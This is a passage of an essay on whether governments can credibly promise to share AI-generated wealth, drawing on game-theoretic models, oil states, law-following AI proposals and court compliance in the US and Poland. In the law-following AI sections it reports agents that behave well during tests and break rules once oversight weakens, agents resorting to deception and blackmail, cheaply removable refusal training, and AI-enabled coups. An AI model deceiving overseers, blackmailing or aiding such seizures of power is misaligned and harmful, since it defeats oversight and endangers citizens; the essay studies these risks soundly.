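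Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters weigh democratic principles against policy. The further apart the candidates are on policy, the more a voter gives up by choosing the more democratic one. Consistent with the model, they estimate that undemocratic candidates would lose 12.9 points if all voters saw little policy difference between the candidates, but 3.0 points if all voters had a strong policy preference.

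They also studied a real case, the 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on the day. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in politically moderate precincts.

These results cast doubt on the idea that a constitution protects rights mainly by defining what counts as a violation. The vast majority of respondents had correctly identified the practices as undemocratic in an earlier round of the survey, but most still voted for their party.

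An unpaid dividend might provoke more anger than the violations in the experiment, which were small steps, many of them technically legal, and did not take money from the respondent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about B, the group that the ruler has left alone, than about A. A government that stopped everyone's payment would hurt its own voters too, but one that stopped payments only in opposition areas could expect most of its supporters to stay loyal.

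### How long constitutions last, and which rights work

Payments from AI might have to continue for many decades, but few constitutions last that long. Marletta cites a 2009 study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, which put the average life of a national constitution at under twenty years.

That average combines very different countries. The US constitution has been in force since 1789, while some countries have replaced theirs every few years. A new constitution may also repeat the old one's promises. Still, a weaker party should not assume that a clause will last fifty years just because it is hard to amend, since governments can replace the whole document.

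Many constitutional rights appear to have little effect even while the constitution is in force. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined six political rights across 186 countries in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties were associated with better treatment in practice, but individual rights such as free speech were not. They argue that the first kind of right creates organisations with the motive and the means to defend it. A union can call a strike when a government attacks it, whereas individuals who lose their freedom of speech have to find one another before they can resist together.

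In later work that bears more directly on a dividend, Chilton and Versteeg found that putting rights to education and health care into a constitution did not meaningfully increase government spending on either. Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of a clause from the kind of country that adopts it. But like those rights, a constitutional dividend is a claim on public money held by millions of scattered individuals. It would probably be safer if the constitution also set up a membership body for the recipients, with its own income and the right to inspect the accounts.

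### Would citizens resist on behalf of foreigners?

A foreign country that has been promised a share is always in A's position. If the leading state stops paying it, the leading state's citizens lose nothing and may even gain, because the money stays at home. In the repeated game, B helped A because it expected A's help later. Foreigners cannot vote or strike in the leading state, so they have little help to offer in return.

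Weingast's 1994 working paper, *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, describes a similar weakness among groups within a country. He sorts groups by how much a regime needs them to survive. Its core supporters are indispensable, and its marginal supporters can bargain hard because it would fall without them. It can safely neglect any supporters it doesn't need. Groups outside its coalition have no recourse if it changes the benefits it promised them, so they have good reason to distrust its offers. Foreigners are normally in this last position, however generous the promise.

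They may have allies inside the leading state, such as exporters who sell to them, emigrant communities, and citizens who think a promise should be kept. Citizens might also worry that a government that cheats foreigners will cheat them next. A constitution could give them more reason to worry by paying the domestic dividend and the foreign share under a single formula, so that the government could not break one promise without tampering with the other.

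The government could cut the foreign share and add the money to the domestic dividend. This would bribe every citizen not to resist, like the bribe the ruler offered B. Few of Graham and Svolik's respondents would desert their party to defend their own democracy, so it is hard to believe that many would do so to protect payments abroad.

The recipient countries could instead coordinate among themselves by agreeing to treat a missed payment to one as a breach against all. Like B, each would be tempted to stay quiet whenever the leading state offered to keep paying those who did. To resist together, they would also need external leverage, such as trade or materials that the leading state still needed.

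## Rulers who no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers

The citizens in Weingast's game restrain a ruler by threatening to revolt. Rulers also depend on a much smaller group, the people who fight for them and expect a reward. Myerson's model of this relationship helps to show how a ruler's promises lose force as he needs fewer supporters.

### Why a ruler might want a court that can remove him

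Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects an income. Challengers turn up at random, and the ruler must beat each one in battle to stay in power. His chance of winning depends on how many captains fight on each side. Captains would rather not fight, so they join a leader only if they expect him to reward them afterwards. But after a victory he can collect the island's income without their help until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep it for himself.

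Suppose each captain deals with the ruler alone and never learns how he treats the others. If the ruler cheats one captain, only that captain deserts, so the ruler can cut the number of captains he pays without losing the rest. Captains foresee this, so few will join him. If the captains instead meet regularly at a court, they soon hear of any cheating (even a colleague's absence is a hint), and all of them can withdraw their support together. Myerson calls a court weak if its loss of confidence only leaves the ruler without help against the next challenger, and strong if it brings him down immediately.

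In his numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler and each rival have 30 captains. A captain needs at least 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler owes them 75 a year in total. If he pays, his expected future income is worth 100 today. If he cheats under a weak court, he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and captains who know this would never join him. Under a strong court, cheating would immediately lose him everything, so he pays. A leader who wants to win power is therefore better off giving his supporters the means to depose him.

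Myerson admits that rulers such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin were able to abuse their courtiers by spreading so much suspicion that nobody could organise against them. He treats such cases as exceptions because his model assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can survive only with willing helpers, an assumption that AI could make false.

### The largest share a ruler can credibly promise

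A simplified version of Myerson's model, which is not in his article, shows how much depends on that assumption. A ruler receives revenue *R* each year and has promised his supporters a share *s* of it. An average of λ challengers arrive each year, and the ruler discounts future income at an annual rate of δ. He survives each challenge with probability *p* if his supporters help him and *q* if they don't.

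If he pays, he keeps (1 − *s*)*R* a year and loses power at a rate of λ(1 − *p*). His expected income is then worth

(1 − *s*)*R* / (δ + λ(1 − *p*)).

If he keeps everything, his supporters leave and his income is worth

*R* / (δ + λ(1 − *q*)).

A selfish ruler pays only if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The largest share he can credibly promise is therefore

*s* = λ(*p* − *q*) / (δ + λ(1 − *q*)).

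The table uses Myerson's values of 0.05 for δ and 0.2 for λ, and then a much lower rate of challenges. In every row, the ruler survives 90 per cent of challenges with his supporters' help.

| How often challengers arrive | Chance of surviving without supporters (*q*) | Largest credible share |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years (λ = 0.2) | 0 | 72% |
| Every 5 years | 0.3 | 63% |
| Every 5 years | 0.8 | 22% |
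| Every 100 years (λ = 0.01) | 0.3 | 11% |
| Every 100 years | 0.8 | 2% |

The first row matches the limit that Myerson derives for a weak court. A strong court can secure more, as in Myerson's example, but only while it can remove the ruler. If machines guarded the palace and obeyed only the ruler, the courtiers could not remove him by voting against him.

Supporters lose influence over a ruler as *q* approaches *p*, because he does nearly as well without them. They also lose influence as challenges become rarer, even if he would need them badly when one came. Overwhelming AI power would probably bring *q* closer to *p* and make challenges rarer.

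Myerson's "battle" can be anything from the Battle of Hastings to a presidential election, so the formula also gives a rough guide to democracies. If a government faces an election about every four years, and cancelling an AI dividend would cut its chance of winning from 60 to 40 per cent, it can credibly promise up to a quarter of its revenue. Voters can keep that leverage after they stop working or fighting for the state, provided the government still holds fair elections and leaves office when it loses.

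### When the promise is to another country

The same formula applies to an outside state only if that state can change the ruler's odds of staying in power, for example by supplying him with weapons or financing his rivals. If he faces a challenge every five years, and losing a foreign ally's help would lower his chance of surviving one from 90 to 88 per cent, the most he could credibly promise that ally is about 5 per cent of revenue. A country that cannot affect his odds gets nothing under this formula, though it may still be able to reduce his revenue by refusing to trade.

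Myerson notes that a ruler's supporters may not care if he cheats people they regard as alien to the court, which could include foreigners. But they can enforce any obligation they choose to treat as a test of his reliability, including a formal constitution. A foreign government would therefore do better to obtain his promise in front of the generals and party leaders he relies on than in a private meeting. The promise would still become less secure if he came to need those people less.

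### How AI could replace supporters

Today even a dictator needs people to guard him, collect taxes and run ministries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve human interests largely because of this dependence. On their account, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. As AI takes over the work, governments could lose their reasons to be responsive without anyone having planned it. Kulveit and colleagues describe three changes:

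- **Tax.** If AI produces most of the output, governments can tax AI profits and have less reason to invest in their citizens' skills.
- **Force.** Police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to attack it. Autonomous weapons would weaken that restraint, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.
- **Law.** AI could draft, interpret and apply laws. Officials would then have fewer chances to use their own judgement, and citizens might find the law too complex to use against the state.

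Each of these would raise *q*. For this to happen, a government only needs enough reliable machines to survive if its soldiers stay in their barracks, not enough to replace every soldier.

A faster route is an AI-enabled coup, in which plotters use AI for work that once required many accomplices. Anthropic's AI model Mythos is capable of serious cyberattacks. The forum post *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that rival companies' models, and eventually open ones, will probably gain similar abilities, so that a small group could disrupt a government by attacking digital infrastructure at the right moment.

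The spread of such tools could also produce more challengers. If one appeared every two years instead of every five, a ruler with a *q* of 0.8 could credibly promise 33 per cent instead of 22. But this helps human supporters only if the ruler needs their help to defeat the extra challengers. If AI defends him instead, *q* stays close to *p*, and he can credibly promise them little, however often challengers appear.

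### What soldiers' refusals have achieved

Soldiers have sometimes decided who governed by refusing to act. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within days.

One commander who refuses orders may achieve very little. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors removed and later imprisoned him, and Chinese troops, including the 38th Army, forced their way into the city in June.

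These cases are dramatic and may not be typical, so they can't show how often refusal works. Expected refusal can also leave no record, because a ruler who thinks his troops will disobey may never give the order. Still, the contrast fits Myerson's argument that supporters have to act together. The Chinese government could replace one general because it had others. AI forces would give a government replacements even if all its generals refused.

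### What oil states suggest about AI states

States funded by oil partly show how a government might behave once it no longer needs taxpayers. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because their income comes mainly from a resource ("rents") instead of taxes on their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 online book, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put many more governments in this position. Schools, courts and roads make citizens more productive, so a state that taxes their work gets a return on what it spends. If AI does the work, that return disappears. A parent may still want a human teacher, but the state has less reason to pay for one. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*.

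Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

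Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" implies. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single autocrat for decades, and each received slightly over $8,000 a person in resource income from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog's figure for Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

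Oman's record on child survival contradicts a claim in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper which argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog, as Drago and Laine report, attribute the much greater generosity of Oman's ruler to a credible threat of revolt. They argue that such threats push autocrats to build welfare states, and that this happened in most of the Gulf monarchies. Whether a ruler shared oil income depended on whether his people could endanger him, as Myerson's model would predict. This is a bad sign for promises to share the gains from AI, because AI might suppress a revolt, which oil money does not do by itself. Drago and Laine add that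 a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later.

Democracies may do better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided the damage. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. But Norway's government still needed people to staff its ministries and armed forces, so its experience can't show whether democratic institutions would survive once AI did that work.

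There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments worse or whether badly governed countries fail to develop anything else. Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and widespread poverty. But minerals still in the ground provide no revenue, and years of war probably explain the poverty better than a government made independent by its wealth.

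An AI state would also depend on others, because its revenue would come from AI companies, which need chips and electricity. These companies and their suppliers could use that dependence to demand a large share for themselves. Ordinary citizens would gain only if those businesses had some reason to side with them.

### Could AI refuse unlawful orders?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could try to make it refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines an agent as a system that matches human experts at any work they do on a computer, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* repeats this definition. Such a system could do the work of most officials and of some of the people who direct weapons.

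Under the proposal described in Hernandez Delgado (2025), *The Law-Following AI Framework*, an agent would pursue its user's aims only within the law and would decline illegal instructions. An "AI henchman", by contrast, would follow its user's orders whether or not they were legal. The law would place duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of a person. For high-risk uses, especially in government, regulators would have to certify an agent before anyone could deploy it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise want to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before the agents receive government power.

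*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, suggests AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such agents could protect a weak country that has no influence over whether the other country's ruler stays in power.

Developers already write *model specifications*, sometimes called constitutions, which set out how an AI system should behave, and they train the system to comply. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems. They also propose that the government change these documents only through a public process, audit any removal of a guarantee, and limit access to models that lack one. If a specification is published, outsiders can at least compare it with the system's behaviour.

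In the formula, such machines would have the same effect as Myerson's captains. Suppose a ruler has a *q* of 0.8 because he has an AI army. If that army stood down whenever he broke his promise, *q* might fall back to 0.3, and the share he could credibly promise would rise from 22 to 63 per cent.

Two gaps would remain even if law-following agents worked perfectly. They would obey the law as it stands, so they would also carry out a properly enacted repeal of the dividend. And unless payment is automatic, a ruler can withhold money by doing nothing, in which case an agent, like a human official, would have no unlawful order to refuse.

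### Who controls the refusal

A human captain refuses to fight because he doubts he will be paid, and the ruler cannot easily remove that doubt, whereas a machine refuses because of its training, which its owner can change. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training commonly used to make it refuse requests. A government that held the weights could remove this safeguard just before breaking its promise. If a company held them, the government would need the company's help but might be able to compel it.

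Foreign states would also have to verify that the leader's known AI systems refuse to break the promise and that nobody has altered them since the inspection. And they would have to verify that the leader has no secret systems, which might require invasive tracking of computing power across its territory. Patell and Guest consider both checks very difficult, partly because the leader will want to protect its technical secrets.

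The safeguard would then have to survive each new generation of AI. A system that refuses an unlawful order might still help build a successor that accepts it. In principle, each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the safeguard. But Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making systems resist changes to their goals, and developers may need to make such changes to correct dangerous mistakes. The same method could also preserve bad rules indefinitely.

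AI systems may not reliably obey the law even when their owners want them to. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that getting AI to refuse certain requests reliably was still an unsolved technical problem. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which agents obey the law during tests and break it once oversight weakens. She cites experiments from 2024 in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. She also cites experiments published by Anthropic in 2025 in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions.

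She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its purpose. An agent that followed only the letter might approve a dividend that inflation had made worthless. To recognise that this defeats the law's purpose, it would need the kind of value judgement that law-following was supposed to avoid.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step, and governments may not wait for later steps. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and observes that this has not come true. Soldiers and officials could insist on law-following systems while the government still needs their help to introduce AI, but they will have much less say once AI has replaced them.

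## Independent courts and whether governments obey them

Even AI systems that obeyed the law perfectly would need someone to decide what the law required, and in most constitutional states judges decide this. A judge can order a government to pay a promised dividend, but she commands no soldiers and controls no money, so she relies on people who answer to the government to carry out her order.

*Judicial independence* means that judges can rule against the government without losing their posts or their safety, and that the government then complies. Either can exist without the other. A government that intimidates its judges may obey every ruling because they avoid ruling against it. Judges may also rule freely and be ignored. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the Lincoln administration was unlawfully holding a man named John Merryman, and officials refused to cooperate. *Remedies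 for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) recounts that case and some opposite ones, citing research suggesting that the Supreme Court decided several cases in Franklin Roosevelt's favour partly because the justices doubted they could enforce a ruling against him.

### Why would a government with an army obey a judge?

One theory is that courts make political bargains last. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, treat laws as something that interest groups buy from legislators with votes and money. If judges obeyed the current majority, a new legislature could cancel an old bargain just by pressuring them. Independent judges keep enforcing the law as its makers intended, so groups will offer legislators more for it.

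Suppose a law brings a group 10 a year, and the group discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. If the law has a 5 per cent chance of losing its effect each year, it is worth about 100 to the group today (10 divided by the sum of the two rates). If judges who yield to political pressure raise that chance to 30 per cent, the law is worth about 29. Legislators who leave judges alone can therefore charge the group more for passing it.

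A government that never expects to lose power doesn't need independent courts to protect its bargains from a successor. It might still want such courts to reassure investors that it won't cheat them itself, but only while it needs their money.

Another group of theories treats courts as insurance. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer argued in the 1990s that politicians leave judges alone when they expect elections to continue and are not sure of winning them. Tom Ginsburg later applied the idea to new democracies. In South Korea, for example, none of the parties that negotiated the 1987 constitution could count on governing, and they created a strong constitutional court. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) models courts as a way for competing parties to restrain each other. In the model, the restraint lasts only if politics is competitive enough, the parties care enough about risk and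 the future, and the judges' rulings are moderate enough for both sides to accept.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers, which is not Stephenson's own, shows why competition matters. A party gains 10 per term in office by ignoring the courts and loses 20 per term in opposition if its rival ignores them. If either side ever disobeys, both will disobey from then on. Let *p* be the share of future terms that the party expects to spend in office. For each future term, keeping the courts is worth on average

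20(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 20 − 30*p*.

A party that expects to govern half the time gains an average of 5 per future term from the arrangement, which can justify giving up 10 today if the party is patient. Once *p* passes two thirds, the party expects to lose from the arrangement in future terms as well, so obeying is not worthwhile however patient it is. A party certain to govern for ever would lose 10 every term by obeying.

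Japan offers some evidence of this. The Liberal Democratic Party governed almost continuously from 1955 to 1993, and Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen found that judges who ruled against its interests in politically sensitive cases tended to get worse postings. Other specialists on Japan dispute their reading, but the finding is what the insurance theory predicts when a party feels safe.

A third account relies on voters. Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's constitutional court, argued that governments comply when the public supports the court and can see whether politicians have obeyed it. Jeffrey Staton found that Mexico's Supreme Court publicised some of its decisions, which makes defiance easier to notice. A ruling on an unpaid dividend could work like Weingast's written rule, by making it clear to everyone at once that the government has broken the rules. The threat of losing votes no longer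 matters if the government stops fearing elections. It may be weak even before then, since few of the Americans Graham and Svolik surveyed would abandon their party's candidate for wanting to ignore unfavourable rulings.

### Counting disobedience in the United States

Since January 2025 the United States has provided an unusually large test of whether a government obeys its courts. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman 2026) reports that opponents of the second Trump administration had filed 1,000 cases against its policies by 19 November 2026. Several organisations have tried to count how often the administration disobeyed the resulting orders, but their totals differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

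According to The Independent's *What order?*, the Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 cases with rulings against it, or about a third. These are accusations rather than findings, and Baude and colleagues accept that some of the 57 are matters of interpretation, though they consider the overall picture right.

The Associated Press used a stricter test. It reviewed hundreds of pages of court records and counted only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reports at least 31 such lawsuits in the first fifteen months, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of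 the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents had appointed 7. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent administrations.

Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) collects judges' statements about noncompliance, including concerns short of a formal finding. It listed 16 cases in September 2025 and 26 that November. By July 2026 the total was 34, and courts had said in over 90 further cases that the government gave them false information, according to the site's co-editor Ryan Goodman in *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Bill Kristol.

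The largest numbers come from immigration detention. A *habeas corpus* petition asks a judge to decide whether the government is holding someone lawfully. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) used an AI model to write programs that searched federal court records, and human analysts then checked that a judge had found a violation in each case. It counted cases, not separate violations. By December, *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) had counted nearly five times as many.

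That is still only 1.4 per cent of the 100,793 immigration habeas cases that Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Tracking the Rise of Immigration-Related Habeas Corpus Cases*, had recorded by 1 December. The percentage almost certainly understates the problem, because many petitions never produce an order that the government could violate, and many violations do not appear in the court file. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and Immigration Judges Refuse to Comply with Habeas Orders* reports that when a New Jersey judge made the government search its own records, it found 52 violations across 547 cases. Another judge called even that list incomplete.

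The violations also vary in seriousness. Of the first 300 cases, 143 involved missing or late filings, some only an hour late. In 110 the government failed to release a detainee on time, and in eight it deported someone despite an order forbidding it. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges almost always got compliance in the end, usually by threatening penalties.

### The government's defence, and the Supreme Court

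The White House denies that it defies the courts. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Higher courts sided with the government in 15 of the 31 lawsuits, by allowing the policy, limiting what the district judge could do about noncompliance, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, argues that if the administration were really defying orders "left and right", it would be losing those appeals.

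His argument confuses whether an order was correct with whether the government obeyed it while it was in force. American law requires people to obey a court order, even a mistaken one, until a court reverses it. In the detention cases, the government has usually blamed violations on administrative errors or poor communication between agencies. Pompilio and Wittes accept that the number of cases overwhelmed understaffed legal offices, but they find the explanations harder to believe when the same violations recur across many districts.

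The administration has treated the Supreme Court differently. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), its chief advocate told five justices, in answer to their questions, that the government would respect the Court's judgments and opinions. Baude and colleagues call this promise perhaps the broadest such concession in American history. They also describe the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador. Officials repeatedly said he would never return, but after the Supreme Court backed an order to facilitate his release, the government brought him back in June 2025, though to face criminal charges.

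A government can formally obey a ruling and still leave the party that won with little. Jouvenal (2026), in *Trump keeps losing in court*, reports that after the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs in February 2026, he used other laws to reimpose tariffs on about 60 countries. In another case, government lawyers had told a judge that they would notify her before work started on a Washington golf course. They gave notice abruptly, and contractors felled 400 trees over a holiday weekend. Deacon and Litman (2026), in *Legalistic Noncompliance*, use that term for claiming in legal language to comply while doing little or nothing that a ruling requires. They warn that judges may come to approve the practice by writing rules under which very little counts as compliance.

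A government that lost a case over an AI dividend could similarly restore the payment and introduce a new tax that took the money back, or announce a review of everyone's eligibility. Judges may grow more suspicious of such moves. *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* (Goodman and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) reports that in *Trump v. Cook* the Court affirmed judges' power to examine whether a president's stated reason is a pretext. But each new reason has to be challenged in a new case, and the recipients go unpaid while the case proceeds.

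The voter theory fits this pattern fairly well, since the government has been most careful where defiance would be most visible. Another possible explanation is that the Supreme Court has often ruled in the government's favour, so the government has given up little by promising to obey it. The insurance theory fits less well. The president's party had good reason to expect electoral defeats, and it lost its majority in Congress in November 2026, yet judges kept finding violations. Officials who will soon leave office may give the future less weight than their party would like.

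### Contempt and the marshals

A person who disobeys a court order can be in *contempt of court*. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, for example through a daily fine or jail until the person obeys, whereas criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) sets out how each works against the federal government, and there is an obstacle at almost every stage:

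- **Prosecution.** For most criminal contempt, the judge has to ask the government's own lawyers to prosecute. If they decline, the judge must appoint someone else, a power that some justices have questioned.
- **Pardons.** The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.
- **Fines.** Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, may limit fines against the government.
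- **Arrest.** The US Marshals Service carries out arrests for contempt, and it belongs to the Justice Department.

A statute requires the marshals to execute all lawful court orders. Presidents have not historically told them to refuse, but a president could do so through the attorney general. *Maybe the Constitution is a Suicide Pact After All* (2025) points out that this would be illegal, but that a court would need the marshals to enforce that law too. According to The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*, a scholar named Noll argues that judges could deputise sheriffs or retired police officers instead. The magazine finds it hard to imagine these deputies arresting officials who have large security details.

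Judges know this and tend to avoid a confrontation. Nicholas Parrillo's 2018 survey of contempt cases against the federal government showed that courts sometimes found contempt but rarely imposed fines or prison, and that appeal courts often halted these penalties. The habeas cases follow the same pattern. One Minnesota judge held a government lawyer in civil contempt in February 2026, as the newsletter Executive Functions reported, but most judges dropped the matter once the government complied. In most of these cases, nobody identified the officials responsible.

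A plaintiff who wins against a government has few ways to escalate if it ignores the judgment. If she got everything she asked for, she generally cannot appeal, because the judgment did her no harm. She usually has to go back to the same district judge, whereas a government that loses can appeal to the Supreme Court. *No Appeal, No Compliance, No Remedy* (2025) calls the result an "appellate void".

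Contempt therefore works mainly because officials dislike the publicity, believe they ought to obey, or fear for their careers, since some expect to need a law licence after they leave government. A government that had replaced its lawyers and marshals with AI systems would employ fewer people with these reasons to obey.

### Capture and repair in Poland

A government that openly defies a court leaves independent judges in place to condemn it. Poland's Law and Justice party, which won power in 2015, first defied the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews legislation, and then took control of it. The government refused to publish a 2016 judgment in which the Tribunal rejected new rules the government had made for it. Within about a year, the party had installed enough of its own choices to control the Tribunal, some of them in seats already lawfully filled, and had little reason to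 disobey it. In 2017 the party also gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that selects judges. Until then, judges had chosen those members.

The most effective resistance came from the European Union. In 2018 a new Polish law forced many Supreme Court judges to retire early. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and Poland reinstated the judges within weeks. In 2021 the court fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to obey another order, about a body that disciplined judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds it owed Poland. The EU could enforce its court's order without marshals because it held money the Polish government wanted.

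Law and Justice lost power in the 2023 election. The Commission released up to €137 billion for Poland in early 2024, largely because of the new government's plans to repair the courts. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked the main reforms. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, succeeded him in August 2025, and the governing coalition lacks the three-fifths majority it needs to override a veto. Into 2026, the status of more than 2,000 judges appointed through the altered council was still disputed. Donald Tusk's government has also declined to publish the Tribunal's rulings since 2024, arguing that the Tribunal is no longer a lawful court. That position is defensible, but it means that both sides now decide for themselves which judges to obey.

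Rulings from outside courts can also come too late, as they did in Hungary. In 2012 Viktor Orbán's government cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed a generation of senior judges. The Court of Justice found the change unlawful that November, but by then others held many of the senior posts, and most of the removed judges never got theirs back. As in Poland, withholding money later achieved more. The Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023, after Hungary strengthened a council that represents judges.

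Both countries were large net recipients of EU money and depended on the European market. The state that leads in AI would more likely make payments than receive them, so no foreign body would have a similar sum to withhold. That state would also need to keep holding elections that its government could lose, since voters, not judges, removed Law and Justice from power.

### Could anyone sue for a promised share?

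Even a court that the government always obeys can enforce a promise only if someone is able to bring a case. American law illustrates in some detail how difficult that can be.

To sue, a citizen must have *standing*, which requires a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone whose cheque failed to arrive would have standing, but someone who complained that officials were running the AI fund badly might not. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retired members of a pension plan alleged that its managers had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they would receive the same monthly payments whether they won or lost. A promise of a fixed sum on a fixed date is therefore easier to enforce than a promise of good management, but it lets a government drain the fund for years before anyone has a claim.

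Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government for money only if Congress has consented. Congress has consented to many such suits, including most claims that the government broke a contract, but it can withdraw that consent. It can also change the law that created a benefit. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and began to draw his pension in 1955. The government then deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and he lost his pension under a recent law that ended payments to people deported on that ground. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court upheld the cut, reasoning that workers do not own their future benefits and that Congress needs to be free to adjust them. Congress could likewise repeal an AI dividend created by ordinary statute, and even fully independent judges would enforce the repeal.

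A contract is somewhat safer. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages, though Congress remained free to change the rules. This protection has gaps. In *Perry v. United States* (1935) the Court found that the government had broken a promise on its bonds but awarded nothing.

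Foreigners face much greater obstacles. The Supreme Court stated in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so they could not rely on a dividend clause written into it. Foreign governments may sue private parties in American courts, but they can sue the United States only with its consent. Congress has also barred the main court for money claims against the government from hearing any claim that depends on a treaty, unless another statute allows it. When Germany asked the Supreme Court in 1999 to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, the justices refused, noting among other problems that the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity, and Arizona executed him the same day.

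Americans with their own legal claim can sometimes sue where foreigners cannot. When the government froze foreign aid in 2025, organisations that held grants and contracts to deliver it went to court. A judge ordered payment, and the Supreme Court refused to set his order aside, but judges later found that the government had kept withholding billions of dollars. If a foreign share of the gains from AI were paid through American suppliers, those firms would have a reason to sue as well as to lobby. But they would be suing for their own fees, so the government could settle with them and still end the programme.

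A recipient state could try its own courts instead. International law generally protects a state from being sued in another state's courts over acts of government, but many countries allow suits over commercial dealings. A promise written as a commercial contract, with an explicit waiver of immunity, would have the best chance of being enforced. The court could then seize the leading state's commercial property within its jurisdiction. This helps only if the leading state keeps valuable property there and is not strong enough to take it back.

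## Parliamentary control of taxing and spending

A parliament that controls taxation can threaten to withhold money before a government breaks a promise, whereas courts usually act afterwards. This threat gives a government that needs the money a reason to keep its word. The best-studied example is England. Its kings repeatedly cheated their lenders before 1688, but by about 1730 the English state could borrow as cheaply as the most trusted governments in Europe.

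### How the Stuart kings treated their lenders

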